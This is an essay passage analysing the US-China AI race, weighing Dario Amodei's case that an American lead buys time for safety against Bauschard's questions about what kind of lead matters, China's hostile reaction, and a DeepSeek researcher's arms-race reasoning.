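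*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's view that the democracies can slow down by themselves only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. He now treats the lead as time that American companies can spend on safety.

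The American lead may be too short to allow enough of a slowdown. If American companies halved their pace and Chinese companies didn't, a six-month lead would run out after a year, and the slowdown would have delayed American AI by six months. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. That would require either China's cooperation or a longer lead, such as the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to secure with tighter controls.

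How much the leader loses by slowing down too much depends on the type of advantage AI gives. Suppose the United States has a six-month lead and slows down by seven months. If AI only helps China build better drones, the United States is a month behind and can speed up again. If the first state to reach some capability level can disarm the other, being a month behind could let China disarm the United States, so the United States would want to keep several months of its lead in reserve.

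Amodei's example suggests the first case. He warns that a lead would let China "militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)". His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), sounds more like the second case. It proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but rejects a complete pause partly because authoritarian states must not be allowed to "build AI first".

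Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about education and AI, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much, and for how long. One country could have the best model while the other has better robots and uses AI in more of its factories. He wants people who warn about a Chinese lead to say whether the capability behind it could defeat American countermeasures, whether China could deploy that capability at scale, and whether the lead would last beyond the next model release.

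Bauschard's questions are the right ones, but the drone example does not answer them. They are also hard to answer in advance, as participants in RAND's exercises found. If the threshold is real, a government that waits for complete answers may act too late. Governments could still use the questions to decide what to protect first, such as nuclear command systems, instead of trying to lead in everything.

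Bauschard also worries about how Beijing would see a large American lead. He cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the AI projects before the advantage became durable. Such actions would follow the same logic as MAIM, but without agreed rules. A longer lead would give American companies more time to work on safety, but it could also persuade China that it had little time left to act.

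China's first reaction to Amodei's plan was hostile. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), the September essay also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and China's commerce ministry criticised it within two days. Chinese leaders could reasonably read the essay as a proposal to slow both countries while keeping the United States ahead. They might accept that in return for safety or trade if they believed the advantage was only a gap, but if they believed in a threshold, they would be agreeing to let their rival reach it first.

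Some Chinese researchers feel the same pressure to race. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, who expects AI to match his own specialist work within a year. Liu says that slowing down would achieve nothing because other companies would continue, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. One researcher's blog post doesn't show what the Chinese government thinks, but Liu's reasoning closely resembles the pre-emption model because he believes the harm will come whatever he does, so holding back gains him nothing.
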